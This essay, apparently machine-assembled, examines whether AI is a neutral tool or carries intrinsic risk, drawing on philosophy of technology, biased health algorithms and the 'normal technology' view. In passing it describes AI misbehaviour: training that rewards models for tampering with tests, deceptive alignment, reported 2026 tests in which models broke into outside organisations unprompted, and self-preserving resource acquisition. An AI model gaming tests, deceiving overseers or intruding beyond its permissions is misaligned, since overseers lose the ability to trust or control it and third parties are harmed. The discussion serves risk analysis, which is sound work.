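# Is AI a neutral tool or does it carry intrinsic risk, and what would a plan for managing its risks involve?

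## What the question asks: malice, neutrality and risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, programming or planning. AI risk management means finding out how such software could do harm and deciding beforehand what to do about it. Much of the argument over how much risk management AI needs depends on the claim that AI systems have no malice but their risks still need deliberate planning. People accept this claim from quite different starting points.

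People who accept both halves of the claim disagree about the reason, and their explanations call for different plans. Some regard AI as a neutral tool that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Others see a normal technology with ordinary hazards, which societies can handle as they handled earlier ones. A third group points out that newer systems carry out many steps on their own. A fourth focuses on training, which it describes as a search for high scores that can produce behavior nobody wanted.

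### Where the claim comes from

The best-known wording is Stephen Hawking's, from his answers to the public's questions on Reddit in October 2015, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had written that AI is dangerous in the same way as any complex, half-understood code, because it behaves unpredictably in rare cases, and that the software itself "has no motives, no sentience, and no evil morality". Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the worry about AI and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence."

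Hawking argued that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, would be extremely good at reaching its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared this to someone with nothing against ants who floods an anthill while running a hydroelectric project. He told another questioner that he was talking about future AI, not the systems of 2015. He thought research should start early because it might take decades.

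Hawking's last book repeats this argument almost word for word, in the extract published in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), but it also warns that AI "could develop a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. That is a different worry, because a conflicting will suggests an opponent, whereas the ants are in the engineer's way by accident.

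Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had made the point more exactly in 2014, in a comment on *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a sceptical essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, reproduced the core of the comment. Russell's primary concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", which does not require consciousness to emerge. He defined quality as the expected utility of the outcome, where a human designer supplies the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. A decision can therefore be high-quality and still ruinous if the designer's rule leaves out something people care about. In an undated set of slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell lists "spontaneous malevolence" among the misconceptions about AI and responds that one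 need assume "only competent decision making".

The most vivid version comes from a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2006 in draft, Yudkowsky 2008 in print). "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, adding that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. People who quote this tend to omit that he was describing an AI that already had molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and could rearrange matter more or less at will. He was not making a claim about the software of his day. The chapter opens with the more modest point that few people would knowingly press a button that caused a catastrophe, so the case to worry about is somebody who confidently believes the button does something else.

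Sceptics can accept much of this. In 2016 Yudkowsky sent the economist Bryan Caplan a list of propositions and asked which ones he denied. One was that an AI need not hate you to hurt you. In his reply to the item before it, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and complained that the rest was jargon.

The idea is much older than any of these statements. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that people should make sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell quotes the sentence in an essay for BBVA OpenMind but omits the part that limits the warning to machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to step in before it is over.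 Wiener gave the example of an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

### Three questions behind the word "neutral"

In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* presented two views of the computer that still fairly represent the disagreement. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the computer to a knife. A knife is a tool for eating that can also be a weapon, and nobody would think of banning knives. Wiener, in an interview printed next to Fano's remarks, compared the computer to magic in old stories, which may deliver what you ask for but doesn't help you decide what to ask for. Fano was worried about who uses the machine, while Wiener was worried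 about what it is told to do. Fano also wanted planning. He thought stopping computers was as hopeless as stopping a river, so the thing to do was build dams.

When somebody calls AI neutral, they may be answering any of three questions.

- **Does it want to harm anyone?** This is a question about motive. For the bottle factory the answer is plainly no.
- **Does it embody values?** A pair of right-handed scissors wants nothing, yet its shape favours some people over others. The neutrality thesis, which holds that technologies carry no moral values of their own and that only their uses are good or bad, is an answer to this question alone.
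- **Can it do harm when nobody intends any?** The bottle factory can, and so can a staircase.

Even if AI has no malice, it may not be neutral, and it may still cause unintended harm. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation, insists that AI is a tool and should stay under human control. She also quotes with approval the view that AI is "a bearer of ideologies", shaping what people take to be true and important. So a person can hold that AI is a tool and deny that it is neutral. It is a mistake to conclude from "AI has no malice" that "everything depends on the user", because this leaves out unintended harm, which Hawking, Russell and Wiener were all talking about.

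### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Intrinsic risk comes from how a system is built or trained, and it remains even when everyone uses the system in good faith. The phrase covers at least three claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that the risk is present in any possible AI, or at least any sufficiently capable one. Fano's knife illustrates this, though he used it to make the opposite point. Any blade that cuts bread will cut a finger, and no design removes the danger while keeping the use. Russell's 2014 comment similarly claims that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and acquire resources, because both help with the assigned task. Hawking was more careful and said that a very intelligent AI "will probably" develop such a drive. Yudkowsky's chapter supplies a reason for this caution. He argued that possible designs vary so widely that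 two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, so any claim about what all of them would do needs a great deal of support.

A weaker claim is that the risk is present by default in AI that developers train in the usual way. Such a risk is real, but a change in the process can remove it. Raw milk, for example, may carry dangerous bacteria that nobody on the farm put there on purpose, and pasteurising kills them.

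The remaining claim is that the risk comes from the complexity of the whole system. On a busy motorway, for example, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and traffic half a mile back comes to a stop. Every driver behaved sensibly and every car worked, so inspecting each car would not reveal the cause.

Hawking and the teacher who wrote to him were already divided along these lines, with the teacher blaming complexity and Hawking blaming goals. If the risk comes from a model's goals, experiments that vary its training should find it. If it comes from complexity, a model could pass every test alone and cause harm only once a company had connected it to other systems. The claim about every possible AI has to rest on argument, because no experiment on present models could establish it.

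### How developers build an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, acting on software or the world without a person approving each one. Developers build an agent in roughly three stages.

In pretraining, engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that are initially random. They feed it text from the web, books and program code, split into fragments called tokens. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An automatic procedure then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model can plausibly continue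 a medical handbook or a scam letter.

**Reinforcement learning on scored tasks.** Developers usually begin this stage by training the model further on sample conversations, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Then they give it scored tasks, such as a programming exercise with automatic tests. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and three pass. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the other thirteen less so. The method is attractive largely because nobody has to explain how to solve the exercise. But the adjustment depends only on the score, so if one of the three passed by tampering with the tests, training also makes tampering more probable.

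Wiener described a forerunner of this technique, a draughts program that reviewed the record of its games, changed the weight it gave to each feature of the board, and after 10 to 20 hours could beat the man who had programmed it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the second International AI Safety Report, an assessment by international experts, found that gains in capability now come increasingly from refinements after the initial training.

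**Connection to software.** The trained model only produces text, so developers wrap it in an ordinary program that gives it a task and reads its output. When the output contains a command in an agreed format (open this file, run this code, send this message), the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Permissions determine what the commands can access or change. Without the loop, the same model is tool AI, which returns information or advice and leaves every action to a person.

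Lanier thought that the danger lay wholly in this last stage. He imagined cheap printed drones that kill people, sent out by teenagers or terrorists in one case and by an AI in the other. He argued that it makes no difference who sends them, because the actuator, the part that touches the physical world, does the damage, and so policy should deal with the actuator. He has a point about drones, but the argument applies poorly to an agent with general access to a computer. The same connection lets the agent repair a database or wipe it, depending on the commands the model produces. Lanier also relied on the fact that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run such a scheme.

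### Hazard, risk and misalignment

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, in the simplest version by multiplying the two. An agent with permission to delete a company's files is a hazard. It remains one if the company keeps backups, but the loss would be smaller. Requiring a person to approve each deletion makes a loss less likely.

However, multiplying probability by severity can give the same result for very different risks. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a day's work and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing a hundred days' work both come to an expected loss of a hundredth of a day. A small firm would easily recover from losing one day but might not survive losing a hundred. People who agree on the probability and size of each loss can therefore still disagree about which to plan for.

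A system is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developer or user, with or without anything like malice. The bottle factory is an example because the program ran exactly as written, but the owner wanted something else. The definition concerns behaviour, so one can apply it without deciding whether software wants anything. Misuse is a separate problem, which Russell's slides describe as the case in which an AI's goals match those of "a nefarious subgroup". He notes that AI shares this problem with synthetic biology and nuclear fission.

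### Where the views part

One disagreement is about whether a person really decides each action that matters. Margaryan reserves the word "agent" for something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on and correct its own conduct, which she says machines cannot now do. She is answering the historian Yuval Harari, who calls AI an agent because it can make decisions by itself. They are partly using the word in different senses. A program that fails Margaryan's test can still act without a person's decision, for example by deleting the wrong files while its user is asleep.

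Another question is whether training creates tendencies that nobody intended. If it doesn't, the risks are misuse and ordinary accidents, and comparing AI to a knife is reasonable. But a model with such tendencies may cause harm even when every user means well, so somebody has to examine the model as well as the people using it.

The views also differ on whether trial and error will catch failures in time. Fano's point about dams holds only if somebody can see the water rising. Wiener doubted that people would see the danger in time when machines outpace their operators, since they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". Trial and error works for failures that are visible, fairly small and slow to spread, and much of the disagreement is over whether AI's failures will stay that way.

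The last question is who should answer for the harm. When someone does harm with a knife, the person holding it is responsible. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations during tests, though nobody had told them to. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, said in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that a human would be strongly punished for the same acts. No court can punish a model, which leaves the company that trained it, the people who connected it to a network and the person who set the task, each of whom can blame the other two.

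## AI as a neutral tool, and the case that tools carry values

According to the neutrality thesis, people are responsible when AI does harm, because only people have values. Many treat this as too obvious to argue for. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull. The paper also quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who pointed out that engineers invented GPS for launching nuclear missiles and it now helps deliver pizzas. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, is unusual in having defended the thesis at length.

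### Pitt's defence

*Ethical Colonialism* (Pitt, 2004) responds to a book that claimed the contraceptive pill has a "built-in normativity" because it changed the relations between men and women. Pitt agreed that the pill had this effect, but said this did not make it an agent, any more than a tree is an agent because he has to walk around it. He added that the pill's developer was a Catholic who wanted to help women with irregular cycles to conceive, so if the pill did carry its maker's norms, they would be those of a tradition that wanted more children. (This simplifies the history, since birth-control campaigners paid for much of the research.) Pitt thought that to learn what values are involved in the pill, one should ask a woman why she takes it and the manufacturer why it chose those materials.

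Pitt's fullest argument is in a 2014 essay, which Miller reconstructs and tries to rebut in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. Pitt argued that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining the artefacts, and they can't. The drawings for a road bridge give numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks either number as a moral value. People also read different values into the same object. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career.

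As a fallback, Pitt allowed that one could say engineers' products reflect values, since engineers do weigh cost against safety. But he argued that we learn nothing about technology in particular from this, because all human decisions reflect values.

Pitt also had a moral motive. He wanted to stop people from blaming a machine's supposed values for what they themselves chose to do. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, side with him largely because his view puts responsibility on users, societies and the institutions that select and regulate technology. So someone who believes technology is neutral can consistently want a good deal of regulation.

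The neutrality thesis can be extended to software. A writer for Stanford CIS (2006) granted that an online system for settling disputes would not be neutral if a programmer built it to disadvantage every European, but argued that the underlying technology is neutral because the same techniques could just as easily favour Europeans. Applied to AI, this argument would make the training method neutral but leave open whether any particular model is. That concedes a lot, because hospitals and banks use particular models.

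As Heyndels points out, Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample would refute the neutrality thesis. A critic can therefore agree that hammers are neutral. A defender who lost that argument could still make a weaker claim, for instance that artefacts always embody conflicting values which cancel out.

### Keeping AI an instrument of human purposes

Margaryan also calls AI a tool, but for a different reason. She argues that people who describe AI as a competitor take agency away from humans and give it to machines, or in practice to whoever designs and controls the machines. People who describe it as a collaborator overlook that collaboration needs partners of similar status who can bear moral responsibility. She prefers to keep a human "at the helm" and cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that AI systems should be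 intelligent tools for human flourishing, not proxies for human agency.

The humanist view is a recommendation, whereas Pitt's thesis is a claim about what artefacts are, so the humanist view can hold even if Pitt is wrong. Margaryan herself does not treat AI as neutral. She warns against becoming dependent on the logic that AI tools encode, which she thinks may erode autonomy and privacy and exploit people's attention.

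Margaryan finds a practical difficulty with the humanist view in a 1960 paper by the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider. He expected people to set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work, but he admitted that people might stay involved mainly to serve the machines. For example, a clerk who must approve four hundred automated recommendations a day is formally in charge of all of them but probably decides very few.

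### Bridges, benches and film

The most famous counterexample to neutrality comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that artefacts can have politics. As Miller retells it, the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways so low that buses could not pass under them, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, but Heyndels replies that even an imaginary racist bridge would refute the claim that tools cannot carry values. He is right about the logic, but a disputed story is poor evidence of how often designers build such bias into their work.

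Winner also distinguished between a technology and particular examples of it. The low overpasses may embody racism even if bridges in general do not. Similarly, a biased model does not show that neural networks in general are biased.

Pitt replies to Winner that any racism here was Moses's own, and that Black passengers would have reached the beach if bus makers had responded by selling lower buses. Miller answers that built-in values outlast the people who put them there. Moses died in 1981 and American attitudes to race changed enormously, yet the overpasses still kept buses out without anyone having to decide this again. Software can last in the same way. In 2016, 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal, and organisations hesitate to replace such systems partly because nobody fully understands them any more.

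This answers Pitt's charge of triviality well, because most decisions don't keep operating for decades after the person who made them has died. It is less convincing about where the values are. A defender of neutrality can say that the values were Moses's and only their effects outlasted him, though those effects are what matter to anyone planning around the overpasses.

Other critics don't rely on the designer's motives. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* points out that people have smothered relatives with pillows, but guns are far more "biased" towards killing. In a reply to Pitt, Allchin's *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'* considers a gun with a two-part trigger that only an adult-sized hand can work. People still do the killing, but a child would find it harder. Miller gives the example of city benches with raised dividers, which stop homeless people from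 lying down, so no guard has to move them on.

The philosopher David Morrow, as summarised by Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi, generalises from cases like these. He argues that technologies add or remove obstacles to what people want to do, and so change behaviour in ways users may not intend. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi object that he sometimes conflates what the designers meant with what the structure allows, and that observing behaviour cannot prove that an object contains a value. They may be right about the word "value", but a gun is more likely than a pillow to lead to a death, and an insurer could price that difference without deciding where values reside.

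Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes have proposed a more exact account, in which an artefact embodies a value if it was designed to promote that value and using it does so because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design dikes to prevent floods, and they do. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because its designers did not make it for that purpose. The account excludes both failed good intentions and accidental effects.

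Van de Poel and Kroes's account has trouble with harm that nobody intended. Miller describes early colour film, which captured light skin well and dark skin badly. Photo laboratories calibrated their colours with a card that showed a white woman. If nobody at the film companies meant to give darker-skinned customers worse pictures, the film does not meet the account's condition about design, but Miller thinks it still reveals tacit value judgements. Heyndels also has a broader account. He argues that a purely physical description leaves out function, which is what makes something an artefact. Physics has no category for a bad hammer, for example. Since observers can identify functions that no designer intended, he counts harmful unintended functions as a source of values too.

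The defenders' reply that the values are still the designers' works for the dike, and few critics would disagree. It works much less well for the film, because there may be no designer who endorsed the outcome. Pitt could say that the film involved only chemistry and no value at all, but that would not make the photographs any better.

Miller notes that Pitt's argument can support opposite conclusions about blame. Arms dealers say they only supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that he had dealt with technical matters, not politics, and later wrote that he had exploited technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. According to an essay on the site of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the neutrality thesis "gives great succour to inventors and engineers". Pitt's own position does not excuse them, since he says that the decisions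 behind an artefact's design and manufacture are full of values, a point missing from the slogan "guns don't kill people".

### Artificial agents that rank their options

All these artefacts are passive. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue that AI agents pose a stronger challenge to the neutrality thesis, using Pitt's own definition of a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. On this definition, values rank the options and move somebody to choose one. Nothing in a bridge does this, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning estimates the reward for each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate, so something in it ranks options and leads to a choice.

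On their view, a system that embodies a moral value needs an internal model that ranks options by their moral merit, and it must reliably choose according to that ranking. This excludes simpler machines such as a cash machine, which reports your balance truthfully only because its programmers told it to display the correct figure, and which contains no representation of honesty. They do not claim that a system meeting these conditions is conscious or has a person's moral standing.

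For evidence they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2023), who had agents play 134 text adventure games in which the player picks from a list of actions. The researchers had labelled the scenes for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, from killing to unfairness. In one scene a masked villain turns his rifle on a rescuer, and the player can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs away. Getting rid of the villain counts as an achievement, so an agent trained only to collect achievements can be rewarded for shooting him.

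Pan and colleagues then gave such an agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements to score each possible action for immorality. The more immoral the model rated an action, the less reward the agent expected from it. The agent with the conscience behaved better in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience's training examples did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, but they lacked the data to check.

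The researchers also tested the language model GPT-4 with and without an instruction to play as a good and moral person. With the instruction, it did slightly worse on deception and better on everything else. It behaved best overall when they also told it not to care about achievements.

Swoboda and Lauwaert say that a technology is not neutral if its design gives good reason to expect results in line with a value. The agents with a conscience or a moral instruction mostly pass this test, but so does the gun with the two-part trigger, so the test does not show that agents are special. The argument about agents in particular is weaker. Pitt requires an endorsement, and it is not obvious that a number attached to an option is one. The ranking also came from the people who labelled the examples or wrote the instruction, and anyone could replace an instruction to be kind with one to be ruthless.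 The Stanford writer made the same point about software that could favour Europeans or disadvantage them.

Swoboda and Lauwaert also claim that if the neutrality thesis were true, giving AI good values would be conceptually impossible. This does not follow, because Pitt could accept that engineers can make a system behave honestly and say that the honesty belongs to the engineers.

AI agents complicate Pitt's recommended method of finding the person who made a choice and asking for their reasons. A woman can explain why she takes the pill. But when an AI agent is thirty steps into a task, its user and developer may both be unaware that step 17 involved a choice. People chose the goal and the training method, but nobody chose that step. So even if all the values belong to people, what happens no longer depends only on how people use the tool.

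### A cost predictor in American hospitals

A much simpler kind of AI system shows how a design can cause harm that nobody intends. US hospitals and insurers use software to decide which patients with complex illnesses should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

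The algorithm used a patient's insurance records, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year. Cost was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for medical need. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% as candidates for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether they should join.

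Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it understated how ill the Black patients were. In a simulation that removed the gap in chronic conditions at the threshold, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

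The researchers then trained new predictors on the same kind of data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

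Both sides of the neutrality debate can cite this case as support. Pitt could argue that people chose cost as the target and people corrected that choice, so the arithmetic itself never held any values. His critics could reply that a hospital could use the product exactly as intended, with no ill will, and still pass over sicker Black patients. By van de Poel and Kroes's definition, the algorithm did not embody racism, because nobody designed it for that. It did carry an intrinsic risk, though changing the target could reduce it.

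The study is no longer recent, and the system it examined was far simpler than a modern language model, but the same mistake appeared in other products. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues reported similar mismatches between what health-care algorithms predict and what their users need to know, including in tools that sort emergency patients by urgency.

Later work also suggests that leaving race out of an algorithm does not necessarily make it neutral. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, used data on 77,836 adults to predict colorectal cancer. Family history of the disease was less predictive for Black participants, possibly because the information was less reliable. The algorithm without race underestimated their risk. Adding race put more of them in the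 high-risk group, which could improve their access to screening.

Researchers also choose targets for their own work. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, examined highly cited machine-learning papers from four years between 2008 and 2019 and identified 67 values in them, most commonly performance. Wanting better performance isn't sinister, but reporting it means accepting some measure of performance, and an accurate prediction of cost would have counted as a success.

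### What neutrality would settle about risk

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) defines an algorithm as neutral only if no values apart from its own aim affect its results. This definition fits algorithms better than the idea that objects contain values. A search engine's aim is relevance, so it is not neutral if the company running it moves its own products up the list. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping service.

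By this standard, the hospital algorithm had little wrong with it as a predictor of cost, but it was still unfair. Predicting medical need would be a better aim, but an algorithm with that aim could not be strictly neutral. Need has several dimensions, such as pain and the danger of dying, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Phillips-Brown makes the same argument about ranking pages by relevance, since there may be no correct order for a long page about an obscure hurricane and a short page about a famous one. He concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself.

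One of his examples is a photocopier that will not copy banknotes. It is not neutral, because protecting the currency interferes with copying, but it is safe. Nobody would say that a ladder with a cracked rung has moral values, but it can kill the person who climbs it. Builders used asbestos to protect people from fire, so by the standard of the sea dike an asbestos fire barrier embodied safety, but its fibres caused fatal lung disease.

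The neutrality thesis, if true, would show that moral responsibility lies with people, but not that AI can do harm only through misuse, or that harm is unlikely or would be small. Whether a hospital manager agreed with Pitt or with Winner, they would have had to compare the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were to discover that anything was wrong, because asking the staff about their intentions would not have revealed it.

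## AI as normal technology with ordinary hazards

The hospital cost algorithm caused unintended harm, and researchers found the mistake and largely fixed it by ordinary checking. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think societies can handle most of AI's dangers in much the same way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

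Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. Nor do they mean predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they pointed out that AI companions and the "AI psychosis" linked to flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not materialised. They reject the idea that AI resembles a new species and that the history of earlier technologies therefore tells us little about it.

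### Slow adoption and the sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting those products, which can take decades. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the early figures for generative AI looked similar. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

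"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a hospital software company, found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

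One of the sepsis tool's inputs recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. This made prediction easy in old records, because the doctor had often spotted the problem first. But a hospital needs the warning before anyone prescribes antibiotics, when that input can't help. Unlike the cost algorithm, the sepsis tool had the right target, but its test was flawed. Nobody meant any harm in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such errors are hard to find in complex models, which gives hospitals and regulators good reason to go slowly.

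### Capability, power and loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate about control, so they instead distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change its environment. A model that can write a perfect payment instruction is capable, but it has no power over a bank's money until someone connects it to the payment system. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction.

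People who worry about superintelligence fear that AI will become more capable, that greater capability will bring greater power, and that sufficiently powerful AI will escape human control. They doubt that anyone can keep a highly capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting a system to act as people intend even when it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but would intervene a step earlier, by preventing greater capability from turning into dangerous power.

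"AI as Normal Technology" bases its optimism partly on the claim that humans, with roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors, can now alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. It considers AI another such tool, and so argues that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people. The paper grants that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess, but holds that few real tasks depend on speed to that extent.

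They also think people have many ways to keep control. Requiring a person to approve every action either turns that person into a rubber stamp or makes the system too slow to compete. At the other extreme, developers can trust the model's own judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends measures in between, most of them borrowed from older branches of engineering:

- Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. One that schedules appointments can read a calendar but not the payroll.
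- Circuit breakers stop the system automatically when some measure passes a set limit, such as the number of files deleted in a minute.
- Reversible actions leave time to correct mistakes. A deleted file might stay recoverable for a month.
- Monitoring alerts a person when behaviour departs from what the operator expects, so that they don't have to watch everything.

The argument assumes that people decide how much power a system gets. This is mostly true, because someone has to grant it access. But a model that is good enough at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody gave it, so its capability directly increases its power. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept that cyberattacks are unusual because agents can carry them out autonomously. They would respond with better defences against that specific risk, and they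 reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic.

### Accidents and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and the organisations that deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market pressure to be enough in many cases and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe safety contributed to these outcomes. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few companies in one industry, where crashes are public and the vehicle's maker is easy to identify.

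"AI as Normal Technology" gives social media as a counterexample to its own argument that market pressure makes companies invest in safety. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, so companies have faced few consequences for neglecting safety. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social media, and market pressure for safety will be weakest where the harm is hardest to trace.

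Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from accidents, in which something malfunctions. A misaligned system works as designed or commanded, like Wiener's bottle factory. The best-known example is an imaginary AI that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by imagining a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so they would discover early if it took instructions too literally.

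The sepsis tool shows the weakness of this argument, because it had also passed its earlier tests. Success in one setting is evidence about another only if the settings are alike in the ways that matter, and here they differed in whether the antibiotics clue was available. A harder case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it an engineering problem and expect defenders to have the advantage, because defenders can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

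Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection to be outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot detect whether the email will be used to advertise shoes or steal passwords, so making the model refuse suspicious requests would block honest users and still miss many criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these defences would also help against a misaligned AI, which would have to get past them just as a human attacker would.

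### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They define the term using a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty, so it doesn't simply mean "unlikely".

In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. This is epistemic uncertainty, which further observation can remove, as it did for YR4. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing stochastic uncertainty, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet. More research will not bring that estimate close to 0% or 100%.

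The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls a risk speculative if we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. The risk of catastrophic misalignment depends heavily on whether the assumptions behind the paperclip story hold for the systems that companies actually build. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they hold, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall probability is 1%, but research that settled whether the assumptions hold would change it to zero or 20%. By contrast, if a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, further study would leave the estimate near 1%.

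The distinction is useful because it shows what research could achieve, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Astronomers didn't ignore YR4, and their job was easier because the asteroid's path obeyed known laws and they had seven years to measure it. AI developers keep changing what researchers are trying to measure. A reassuring result about one generation of models may not apply to the next, so uncertainty can return after it has been resolved.

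### Perrow's normal accidents

Incentives and testing work best when somebody can trace an accident to a faulty part or a careless person. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems such tracing is often impossible. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

The accident began when pumps stopped and the reactor shut down as designed. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Each decision made some sense given what the instruments showed.

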